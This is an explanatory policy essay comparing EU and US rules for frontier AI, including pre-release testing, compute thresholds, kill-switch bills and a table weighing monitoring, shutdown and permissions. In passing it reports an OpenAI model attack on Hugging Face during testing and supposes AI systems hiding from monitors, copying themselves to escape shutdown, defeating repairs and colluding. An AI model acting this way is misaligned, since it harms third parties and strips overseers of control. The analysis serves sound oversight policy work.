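Many safeguards begin at release, but companies use their models before then. Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls this a large blind spot in policy. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she points out that the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack wasn't due for release, so a test tied to release would have come too late.

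She suggests running the same tests every three months on a company's best models, whether or not it plans to release them. She also points to banking, where teams of regulators work inside large banks, and to biological research, where laboratories need stronger protection for more dangerous material. Amodei similarly proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

Regular internal testing would help on either view. It would show how capable the strongest models are, and testers could also examine what those models can access and who monitors them. But a new model can do a great deal of work even in a three-month gap between tests, so a company would also need to assess the model before first using it.

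### The European Union's mixture

The European Union's AI Act starts with training compute and then considers much else. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

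| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Size of the model |
| Quality or size of the training data | What went into training |
| Training compute | What went into training |
| Kinds of input and output | What the model can work with |
| Test results and ability to learn new tasks | Capability |
| Autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Deployment, at least in part |
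| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Scale |
| Number of registered end users | Scale |

A small but widely used model could therefore come under the stricter rules. This closes some gaps in the compute threshold, but only if officials notice the model and act, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

The Act regulates some uses separately. For high-risk ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its decisions and stop it. This deployment safeguard depends on reviewers having enough time and attention. It also applies only to certain types of use, so thousands of agents writing software inside an AI company would not normally be covered.

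The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply. Stix and colleagues note that it treats loss of control as a systemic risk. It also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It asks developers to consider three kinds of source for these risks:

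- Capabilities include skill at cyberattacks, long-term planning and automating AI research.
- Propensities include misalignment, unreliability and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.
- Affordances and related factors include access to tools, human oversight, the way a developer releases the model and the number of users.

The code thus leaves open which view is right. A developer has to consider every kind of source but has a good deal of freedom in judging how much each one matters.

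The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act as passed, the duties for most high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

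### The American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals in Congress for regulating such models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with shutdown.

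| Proposal | Main limits | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
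| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan; not law |

The Kill Switch Act is the clearest attempt to limit deployment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies and would require developers to report some incidents, including any that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the reporting requirement covers only events outside structured testing. The July attack began during a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it, even though the sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the bill.

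MONITOR would amount to a licensing system. Its approval requirement applies at release, so that requirement alone would do little to limit the internal use of unreleased models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but hasn't formally joined the revised version. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act combines the two views most fully. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much goes into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would help with the problem of firms saving money by removing approvals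 while others pay for the accidents.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Maloy is the only Republican supporting any of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons on cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would grow about 14-fold in that time, so rules written for today's agents could be badly out of date by the time they take effect.

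### What each measure is worth if the other view is right

A limit is a better investment if it still helps when the theory behind it turns out to be wrong:

| Measure | Main threat it answers | If the other view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | A powerful new model that nobody has checked | Smaller models can still do great damage when people run them carelessly |
| Capability thresholds | Expert help to attackers, takeover by a misaligned system | Systems below the threshold can still cause accidents in bulk |
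| Slowing development | AI improving faster than people can make it safe | Organisations gain time to improve their controls, if they use it |
| Banning superintelligence | Permanent loss of control to a system that out-plans people | People lose the benefits, and existing systems stay as dangerous as before |
| Narrow permissions | Accidents, hijacked agents | They work until a system can get access for itself |
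| Human approval | Serious mistakes that a person could recognise | Reviewers approve plans that they can't judge |
| Caps on numbers and speed | Bulk fraud, cascading failures, group attacks | One very capable system may be dangerous without many copies |
| Monitoring | Cheating, break-ins, faults that build up | A capable system may hide, but early signs in weaker ones are still useful |
| Shutdown | A system that is doing damage and won't stop | It fails once the system has a copy elsewhere |
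| Recovery plans | Outages and destroyed data | They help unless the system keeps defeating the repairs |
| Security for model weights | Theft of a powerful model | It also prevents a thief from running the model without its owner's limits |
| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Dangers that a company misses or conceals | They can examine the way a company runs its models as well as what the models can do |

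On both views, the case is strongest for securing model weights and using outside evaluators. Someone who steals a model gets its full ability and decides how to run it. Evaluators who can see inside a company can check both its capability tests and the permissions it gives its agents. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and mandatory testing even though he disagrees with Amodei about much else, which suggests that people can support these measures without accepting Amodei's whole plan.

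Narrow permissions, monitoring and recovery plans are worth having even if the capability view is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for superintelligence, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Preventing those problems is useful, and monitoring can reveal misalignment while people can still correct it. But a good record with weak systems could persuade a company to trust the same limits with much stronger ones.

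Someone who holds the deployment view could support a modest slowdown to give companies time to fix their permissions and train staff, but would want proof that the companies were doing so. A long pause is much harder to justify on that view. Davenport's limit of about ten agents would restrict a great deal of harmless work and still allow a company to run one superhuman system.

Rules on how AI companies use their own newest models deserve priority. Limiting what these models can change when they run as agents would reduce accidents, and delaying their use in research would slow the feedback loop that worries people on the capability side. A regulator would also have only a few companies to inspect, rather than every business that uses an agent.
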